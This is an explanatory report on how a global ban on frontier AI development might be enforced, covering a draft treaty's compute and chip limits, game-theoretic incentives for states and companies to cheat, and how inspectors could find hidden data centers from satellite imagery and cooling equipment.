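# Enforcing a Global Ban on Frontier AI Development: Covert Projects, Distrusted Inspectors and Abuse of Power

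## What a global ban would forbid and who would enforce it

A global ban on frontier AI development would be an agreement among governments to stop making AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, the kind that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer as chatbots and software agents. The proposed bans mainly aim to prevent superintelligence, a future AI that would surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. People who want a ban fear that nobody could control such a system and that it might cause human extinction. Whether governments could enforce a ban is a separate question from whether they should want one, and it depends partly on how many computer chips a forbidden project needs and who could notice them.

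The fullest draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. It contains fifteen treaty articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to study and revise.

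### Chips, algorithms and data

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. Training requires computing power, algorithms and data.

Computing power is the easiest input to count. Analysts measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Developers train models on specialized chips that differ in speed, so analysts state computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Algorithms are the methods used to build and train a model, from its structure to the procedure for adjusting it. Algorithmic progress means improving these methods so that the same computing power produces a more capable system. Data is the text, code, images and other material from which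 the model learns.

If a ban controls only one of these, AI can still advance through the others. Suppose governments cap the size of training runs but leave research alone. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that pace, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take a hundredth of that in a little over four years, and the cap would no longer stop the systems it was meant to stop. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to almost two years of progress at the usual rate.

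If governments banned the research but did not restrict chips, developers could still run their existing methods on larger clusters, which account for much of the progress of recent years.

Data is hard to control because files can be copied easily and nobody can inventory them, so the draft does not cap it. Scher and colleagues instead count the selection and generation of training data among the methods that a ban must cover, and they would have inspectors examine the data used in any large training run. Chips are much easier to control because they are expensive, specialized and made in very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors in them. The draft therefore starts with chips and adds limits on research to keep the chip rules effective.

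### The limits in the draft

Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training (fine-tuning or post-training) above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement took effect. Runs above 10^22 FLOP but within these limits would need prior approval. The developer would hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train a model below 10^22 FLOP without approval.

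Any linked or co-located set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) would have to sit in a declared data center, one that its government has reported to the supervising body and opened to monitoring. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every set above this limit. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models, subject to chip-use verification, which checks that chips in a declared data center run only permitted work.

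The hardware limit makes sense only alongside the training limit, because the number of chips determines how long it takes to reach 10^24 FLOP. Chips do not reach their rated speed in training, and 40 percent of it is a reasonable assumption. Sixteen H100e then deliver 16 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 156 million seconds, or five years. Larger clusters would take far less time.

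| Cluster size | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (limit on fine-tuning) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (limit on new training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 10,000 H100e | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

The largest cluster that escapes registration would thus need five years for a run that a big data center finishes in a few days. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50 percent utilization and a less precise number format, in which the same chip works about twice as fast. Two years is still slow, but a patient group could wait that long.

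Other limits in the table leave a thinner margin. An unregistered cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, which Scher and colleagues accept because models trained with that much compute have so far looked harmless. It could also pass the fine-tuning limit in six months, or in about ten weeks on their faster assumptions, so that limit is much weaker than the one on new training. All these times assume that training methods don't improve. If the number of operations needed keeps falling threefold a year, then after one year sixteen chips would need about twenty months to match what 10^24 FLOP can achieve today, and after two years they would need under seven.

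The ban would restrict research that advances AI capabilities or weakens verification. In the draft, this restricted research includes better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways of training a model across small scattered clusters, and the design of more efficient AI chips. The supervising body would ban some of this work outright and monitor the rest. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

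A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times as much compute in training, and by then between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because some algorithmic progress would probably occur despite the ban. Existing models above the ceiling would remain legal to run. Many are public downloads that no treaty could recall, so the draft limits only how much more anyone may train them.

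This leniency depends on a judgment by Scher and colleagues that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgment may not apply to today's models, because AI systems now do a growing share of the leading companies' own research. If current models are capable enough, supervisors would have to control what existing models do as well as what developers train, which Scher and colleagues warn would require more invasive measures.

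### Who would watch and who would act

Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Enforcement means preventing, deterring and punishing violations. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, verification might work well enough for a satellite to photograph an undeclared data center, but enforcement would still fail if no government were willing to act on the picture.

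Scher and colleagues build the agreement around the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. The two countries would form the first Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other members. An international supervising body under the Council, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor compliance and coordinate inspections. Its staff would keep the register of chips, maintain the list of approved techniques and define which research is restricted. In an emergency its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

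The supervising body would have no intelligence service of its own. It would depend mainly on whistleblowers and national technical means for evidence of secret projects. "National technical means" is a treaty term for the satellites, intercepts and other remote intelligence of its own that a state uses to check on others without their consent. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, and the supervising body would have to share everything it learned with both countries. Scher and colleagues doubt that either government would rely on anyone else's analysis.

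Enforcement would also be up to states. Each would outlaw the forbidden activities at home and set up an agency to penalize researchers who broke the rules. If a state broke the rules, the Council could order extra monitoring or call for sanctions, and members could use force as a last resort.

Any government could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but under the consensus rule the Council would have to approve it unanimously. As drafted, the text would therefore let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other with only its own intelligence and whatever pressure it could bring. Between these two countries, which matter most, the draft works more like a Cold War arms treaty, in which each side watched the other and decided for itself what to do, than like a police force with jurisdiction over both.

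### Secret cheating, open breakout and the likely violators

Defection, or breaking the agreement, can be secret or open. A covert project is AI development that breaks the ban and is hidden from the other parties. In a breakout, a party openly leaves the agreement and races to the forbidden capability before others can respond. Inspectors and satellites help mostly with covert projects, since a breakout is already public. The outcome of a breakout depends on how long the project needs and how fast other governments move.

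The draft would let the world's AI chips survive so that people can keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that this could leave little time to react if a country broke out of the ban. Destroying the chips would allow much more time, because the country would first have to rebuild an industry, which they think might take a decade or more. To compensate, they would gather chips in known places, where other states could disable them if necessary. A country that withdrew would also have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or destroy its large clusters before it left, but a government determined to break out has little reason to comply. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test a bomb despite sanctions.

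Violators differ in their resources and in how much they can hide. A **secret state program** is the most formidable, because a government can spend heavily, build inside military sites, and sabotage the domestic search for chips that the agreement obliges it to conduct. Here, Scher and colleagues worry most that each great power would assume the other was holding chips back, and that this suspicion alone could wreck the agreement. Governments that never signed pose a related but open danger, and the draft agreement would deny these governments AI chips and the machines that make them.

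A **known company** has skilled staff and plenty of chips, but its large data centers would be on the register. Its most likely violation is therefore misuse of declared hardware, such as training a new model while claiming to serve customers with an old one. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. Other states would want to know whether the company's own government was deceived or took part in the deception.

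A **small group or lone researcher** could own up to 16 H100e without registering anything. By the arithmetic above, they could not soon reach 10^24 FLOP, but they might come up with a method that needs far less hardware than today's or a different approach to machine intelligence altogether. Counting chips would not reveal such an effort, which Scher and colleagues concede might involve only a few people and ordinary computers.

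### A monitored slowdown instead of a ban

Some people who want to avoid a race to superintelligence would continue development under joint control. *AI 2040*, by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes one such scheme, Plan A, in a year-by-year scenario. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 on the group's timeline.

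The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that each side may audit. Companies would resume training in the early 2030s under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising the limit at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The plan has no single global regulator. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary of an interview about the plan that each government would keep authority over the companies in its own country and could check on the others.

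For inspectors, the *ai 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, differs from a ban mainly in how much they could see. It would make almost all AI research public at once, including code and experiments, while keeping finished models locked inside guarded data centers. It treats a ban as a separate option that governments could check with chip declarations and physical inspections, without looking at anyone's algorithms. Needing less access is an advantage of a ban, but a smaller one than it seems, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would still have inspectors read the code and data for mid-sized runs.

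A ban would also change how easily covert projects could catch up. The supplement contains a very rough guess that about two-thirds of algorithmic advances would leak under full transparency, and covert projects could use them. If a ban held, there would be few new advances to leak. But the frontier would also have stopped advancing, whereas under Plan A a covert project would have to catch up with official projects that were still making progress.

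The two camps disagree most about the length of a halt. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes Plan A's view that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" and give way to another race. A longer halt, according to Plan A, also gives a hidden project more time to succeed. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that alignment may take decades and that an agreement should allow for a wait that long. Plan A does accept that a halt is the better choice if the deal is stable and building more capable systems early does little for safety. Both schemes must start by finding the chips, so an estimate of how many a country could hide matters to both.

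### Where politics stands in late 2026

No international ban is in force. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. They also state that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist.

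The United States relies on voluntary commitments, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Axios reported in September that the United States and China would open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump spoke of joint guardrails but gave no details. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to a ban, with joint declarations and secure channels in the first two stages and negotiations over limits on training starting in the third.

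The closest thing to a ban in American politics is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and take control in January 2027. This improves the prospects of AI legislation in general, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

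Even if such a law passed, it would bind only one country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

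## Why a party to the ban might break it

A government that joins a ban gives up its chance of building superintelligence first and trusts others to do the same. Cheating becomes attractive when the potential gain is large, the project is likely to work and inspectors are unlikely to find it. An inequality relates these quantities.

### When cheating pays

Let G be what success is worth to the cheater, s the chance that a covert project succeeds if nobody detects it, d the chance that others detect it in time to stop it, and P the penalty if they do. Count compliance as worth zero. The project escapes detection with probability 1 − d and then succeeds with probability s, so the expected gain is (1 − d)sG. The expected penalty is dP. Cheating pays when

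(1 − d)sG > dP

A ban deters cheating only if d, the chance that inspectors catch the project in time, is greater than sG/(sG + P). If the expected prize sG equals the penalty P, d must be above 50 percent. If sG is nine times P, d must be above 90 percent.

Cheating has to be caught in time because a state that had built a controllable superintelligence might be beyond punishment, unlike a bank robber caught a year after the crime. Deterrence also depends on the cheater's own estimates. A government that wrongly believes its project is well hidden will go ahead, and inspectors who failed to deter it will then have to stop it.

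People who favor racing think G is enormous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might never catch up. If he is right, few penalties short of war would come close to matching G. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects some reasons to doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and other scholars expect spies to erase any lead quickly. On those views, G is a large but ordinary advantage that sanctions might outweigh.

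### When success endangers the cheater

So far G has assumed that the cheater controls what it builds. Suppose instead that success ends in catastrophe with probability q, at a cost D to the cheater, and otherwise brings a win worth W. Then

G = (1 − q)W − qD

and G turns negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, q has to pass 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, arrives at the same thresholds.

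The effect on detection is uneven. The table assumes that a win is worth nine times the penalty, that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a win is good, and that the project is certain to work if nobody finds it.

| Chance that success ends in catastrophe | Value of success, as a multiple of the penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 90% |
| 2% | 7.2 | 88% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 82% |
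| 8% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 10% | 0 | none |

A government that puts the risk from frontier AI at 5 percent is almost as hard to deter from breaking the ban as one that sees no risk. A government that puts it at 10 percent will comply without deterrence, provided it trusts everyone else to comply.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

That proviso separates two situations in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In a stag hunt, a side does better by cheating only if it doesn't trust the other to hold back. The name comes from the example of two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A stag hunt is sometimes called a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

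Whether a model of the AI race comes out as a prisoner's dilemma depends mostly on whether it includes catastrophe. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety while its rival carries on always loses by this measure, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula has no term for catastrophe, on the grounds that leaders feel the threat from a rival now and the threat from uncontrolled AI only later. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding surprise weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to the model makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the model includes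 the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

The exact boundary is easiest to see in a model from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two equal countries choose between careful and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. A careful country facing an accelerating one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. Acceleration against a careful rival raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and each bit of that chance is worth A − B, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

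(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a stag hunt when the cost is larger. Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. The temptation is then 0.25 × 80 = 20, and any shared cost above 20 makes mutual restraint stable. If acceleration raises the chance of winning only to 60 percent, the temptation drops to 8. Limits on hardware could therefore help stabilize a ban even when they don't stop a covert project, because they reduce how far ahead a cheater can get. One caution is that somebody always builds AGI in this model, so its careful option is a slower race and not a ban.

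### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to build superintelligence should also accept that the race is a stag hunt, in which both sides would rather neither built it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and it would probably have emerged too fast for careful testing. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's political order.

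Not all of this applies to secret cheating. A rival can only attack a project it has found, so the danger of war belongs with detection and the penalty in the inequality above. Concentrated power harms citizens and democratic institutions, but the leader who orders the project may expect to hold that power and count it as a gain. That leaves loss of control, and the argument depends heavily on how likely leaders think it is.

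Even in a stag hunt, a government that distrusts its rival will race. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, so it races because that carries the lower risk. Verification that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

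They add that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work, since mutual restraint is worth so much more than a race. Their illustrative payoffs support this. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race; if only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than 11 percent confident that the other will. (Their printed table swaps the cheater's and victim's payoffs, which would make restraint best in every case.)

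But these payoffs make being cheated barely worse than racing. Suppose instead that a cheated state loses 100 and an open race costs 50, because each side has an even chance of losing it. The state now needs to be 86 percent confident that the other side is complying. The more a government fears being the only one to comply, the better verification must be, and governments that think in terms of decisive military advantage fear this very much.

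### Would leaders share the fear?

The hopeful argument is that once leaders understand the danger, their incentives change and a ban becomes mostly a matter of reassuring one another. This is true only if leaders believe that catastrophe is fairly likely, care about it much more than about winning, and know that their rivals feel the same.

Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, thinks the first belief would backfire, because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake. He is partly right. Believing that the technology is powerful raises both W and D and may leave the threshold unchanged. Only the belief that nobody can reliably control it raises q.

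Some people close to the decisions hold that belief. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and President Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control. Amodei and Musk are building the technology anyway. This shows that fear alone doesn't produce restraint, but it doesn't refute the hopeful argument, because players in a stag hunt would be expected to act this way without trust.

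Heads of government may be less worried. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it, and quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are more optimistic in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), citing the open letters, opinion polls, summits and government safety institutes since 2023. These show rising concern, but they are weaker evidence of what a government would sacrifice, because none of them required anyone to give up a capability.

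The second condition is harder to test. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argues that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The essay replies that this holds only for someone who thinks catastrophe would be no worse than victory would be good, and most people would consider extinction far worse. But an individual may weigh the two outcomes differently. One reader of the essay pointed out that superintelligence might allow an aging decision-maker to live more or less forever.

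Leaders may also disagree about the risk, a case that both Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues leave to future work. The table above gives some idea of what could happen. Suppose one government puts the risk at 10 percent and the other at 2 percent. The first has no wish to cheat on a rival it trusts, but the second will cheat unless its chance of being caught is above 88 percent. If the first knows this and doubts its inspectors, it can no longer trust the second and has a reason to race too. One skeptical great power is enough to end cooperation in the stag hunt, and so is a mistaken belief that the other side is skeptical. Governments can also profess a fear they don't feel, so what a government has already given up is more useful evidence than what it says.

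### Leader and laggard

Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead of its rival and ask how bad losing control must be before each prefers to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the outcome, where the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning if both states behave alike. The figures are multiples of the value of a safe win.

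| How bad losing control must be for a state to pause | Equal rivals | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other side pauses | 0.8 | any cost | 1.6 |
| Even if the other side races | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 |

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, equal rivals are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does too. If one rival is ahead, it pauses and the other uses the pause to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. It disappears when losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and anyone who takes extinction seriously would easily put the cost above that.

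The leader looks trustworthy here partly because the model defines a pause as both states taking full precautions, after which one of them still wins. The leader therefore keeps its 73 percent chance of winning. A ban lasting decades would give the leader no benefit from its lead, so it would be more tempted to break the ban than the table shows.

The size of the leader's lead also matters. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow down alone, given that no other country can produce a frontier model. If no other country can, the United States would risk little by complying, even if it doubted China's good faith. But Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, which suggests that complying would be riskier.

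The state that most wants the deal may also have more reason to break it later. In a reply to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of Plan A, one of the plan's creators wrote that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. A ban stops the leader from pulling away, but once the leader has stopped, even a modest covert project could put the state behind in front. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's offer of access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China and repel Washington, while a deal that froze the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. A ban shares less technology than Plan A, but it would also freeze the leader's advantage, and a government that feels it signed on unfair terms has another reason to cheat.

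### Companies and their investors

A company's incentives to break the ban differ from a state's. Its shareholders keep much of the profit from a breakthrough, can lose no more money than they invested, and share the harm from a catastrophe with everyone else. But a company has no army to protect it from enforcement, and its managers can go to prison.

Companies may therefore find it easier to weaken the rules than to break them secretly. The people behind Plan A expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose the power they are now accumulating. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought notes in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the chip designer Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. Under a ban, similar lobbying could lead to higher training limits, narrower definitions of forbidden research and slower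 inspections. These changes would not be cheating or require secrecy, but they would make later cheating easier and give rival governments grounds to suspect that a state is tolerating violations by its own companies.

### Outsiders and criminals

States that never signed break no promise by building frontier AI, so the only penalty they face is whatever the members impose. Most would find the work very hard without imported chips, but their number still matters. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to shrink the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. The reason is that each additional state raises the chance of a covert project. If twenty states could each run one, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about one in three.

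The usual example of a criminal group that might break the ban is a Latin American drug cartel. One skeptic of the draft treaty asked how governments would stop a cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels have plenty of money and an interest in unusual technology, and governments have failed to defeat them for decades. The skeptic expected a ban to leave many useless chips for sale and some researchers willing to defect.

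A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the chips would still be useful, since people running existing models legally would compete for them. Member states would crack down on smuggling much as they do with materials for weapons of mass destruction. Few people know how to build frontier AI, and those who do would face pressure from colleagues and the police.

In terms of the inequality, the exchange is about s, the project's chance of success. A cartel's leaders already face life imprisonment or death, so P, the extra penalty, is near zero, and no realistic chance of detection would deter them. But the project would probably fail, which protects the ban for as long as frontier AI needs thousands of chips and rare skills. That protection would weaken badly if someone found a method that worked on ordinary hardware.

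### How the temptation grows

A ban that is stable when governments sign it may not stay stable, partly because of the hardware it leaves in place. Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry tinder. Plan A would hold back software from about 2030 while computing power grew roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's creators estimate that each tenfold increase would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, by about five times. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times faster) and about a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

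Published but forbidden algorithms would further raise the risk that a party breaks the ban, since a defector could use them at once. Each party would know that a rival could finish within days and would be tempted to move first. Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan overall, leans toward halting the growth of computing power and letting software advance slowly. But software leaks to covert projects far more easily than chips do.

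A ban has less of this problem because it restricts research as well as training. It still has some, because the draft by Scher and colleagues lets factories keep making chips for declared data centers. If the world's stock of chips grew tenfold, a defector who seized its share could finish a forbidden training run in a tenth of the time, leaving others less chance to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a useful way to test any agreement, which is to ask how much defecting first raises a party's chance of winning. Under a ban that allows chips to accumulate, that increase grows every year.

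Progress in safety, the ban's own purpose, could have the same effect by removing some of the fear that kept governments in the ban. If researchers use the halt to bring the chance of catastrophe down from 10 percent to 5 percent, the chance of detection needed in the earlier table rises from zero to 82 percent.

States often keep agreements because cheating would lose them future cooperation. A ban also cannot rely on this incentive, because AGI would arrive only once and end the game, as Abraham and colleagues point out. In the version of their model where each country sticks to one policy, restraint survives if its regular benefits are large enough to offset the temptation to cheat. When the chance that AGI arrives in the next round rises from 10 to 50 percent, the benefits needed become nine times larger, so cheating is most tempting when AGI is closest.

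A new government may also break a ban that an earlier one signed. Its leader may see less danger in frontier AI than the leader who signed, or more to gain from developing it before the next election. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to share safety test results, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal collapsed after a change of leadership in one of its parties, even though verification was working. The deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from a few months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

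New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down more slowly. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites the collapse of the START treaties after some thirty years as a reason not to rely on a permanent halt. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But a ban on superintelligence might have to last for decades, and even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up. At 3 percent a year, the ban would have a 54 percent chance of lasting twenty years and a 30 percent chance of lasting forty.

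## Finding hidden data centers and unaccounted chips

How well inspectors can deter cheating depends largely on whether they can find the cheater's chips. They can search for the data center where the chips run, or count the chips that factories have made and trace where each one went. Each method can detect chips that the other misses. A satellite may photograph a data center full of chips that appear in no record, and a count may show that 100,000 chips are missing without showing where they are.

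*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed catalogs of ways to check an AI agreement. It adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and builds on a handful of papers published since 2023. Under this framework, a verifier has to confirm that declared data centers do only what their owners report (chip-use verification) and that nobody is running undeclared ones. A cheater will exploit the weaker check, so even flawless monitoring of declared sites does little good if a government can hide another one. Baker and colleagues favor tracking chips rather than electricity or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space.

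### Searching for the building

A large data center needs a large power supply. Its chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so it also needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of which usually stands outdoors.

The research organization Epoch AI finds and measures data centers from public evidence. According to its *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

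A search for a data center usually starts with a tip from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Once Epoch AI knew that some were in Madison County, its analysts searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Another time, while looking for a Meta data center, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

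Free satellite images are taken often and, though blurry, show cleared land and new roofs. Commercial images at 30 centimeters per pixel show individual fans. Thermal images, which Epoch AI sometimes gets from drones, help establish whether a finished site is running. They don't show what is producing the heat, however, so a hot site could be a metal smelter rather than a data center.

Permits provide some of the missing information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators and often comes with blueprints and the owner's name.

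A secret state program on a military base would publish no permits, but it would still need transformers, generators, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore supplement satellite images with supplier audits and analysis of power use. Inspectors could ask manufacturers where large orders went, and ask grid operators about demand that no known customer explains. This evidence can only raise suspicion, so inspectors would have to enter the site to settle the question. The United States or China could refuse to let them in under the draft's consensus rule.

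### From fans to chips

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates how much computing power is inside. The calculation starts with the type, number and size of the cooling units. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, based on features such as the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

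Cooling capacity then gives IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

IT power = cooling per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead is there because lights and power supplies also give off heat. The next step is to work out which chips are inside. If nobody has announced this, Epoch AI infers it from the owner and the opening date, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. The number of chips follows:

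number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the network equipment. It comes from one Nvidia system, and Epoch AI adjusts it for other systems. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the total in H100e.

Suppose a building has 120 MW of cooling and an overhead of 1.2, so its IT power is 100 MW. If each chip draws one kilowatt and does the work of 2.5 H100s, the building holds about 57,000 chips, or 144,000 H100e.

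In principle, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. In practice, Epoch AI reckons its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which puts the building in the example between 100,000 and 200,000 H100e. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of its chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

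At a covert site, the type of chip would be hardest to guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 79 MW of IT power for each of five buildings, two of them not yet built. The first, which opened in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100 equivalents. The last, due in July 2028, would hold about 400,000. An inspector who knew a building's power supply but not the age of its chips could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of ten.

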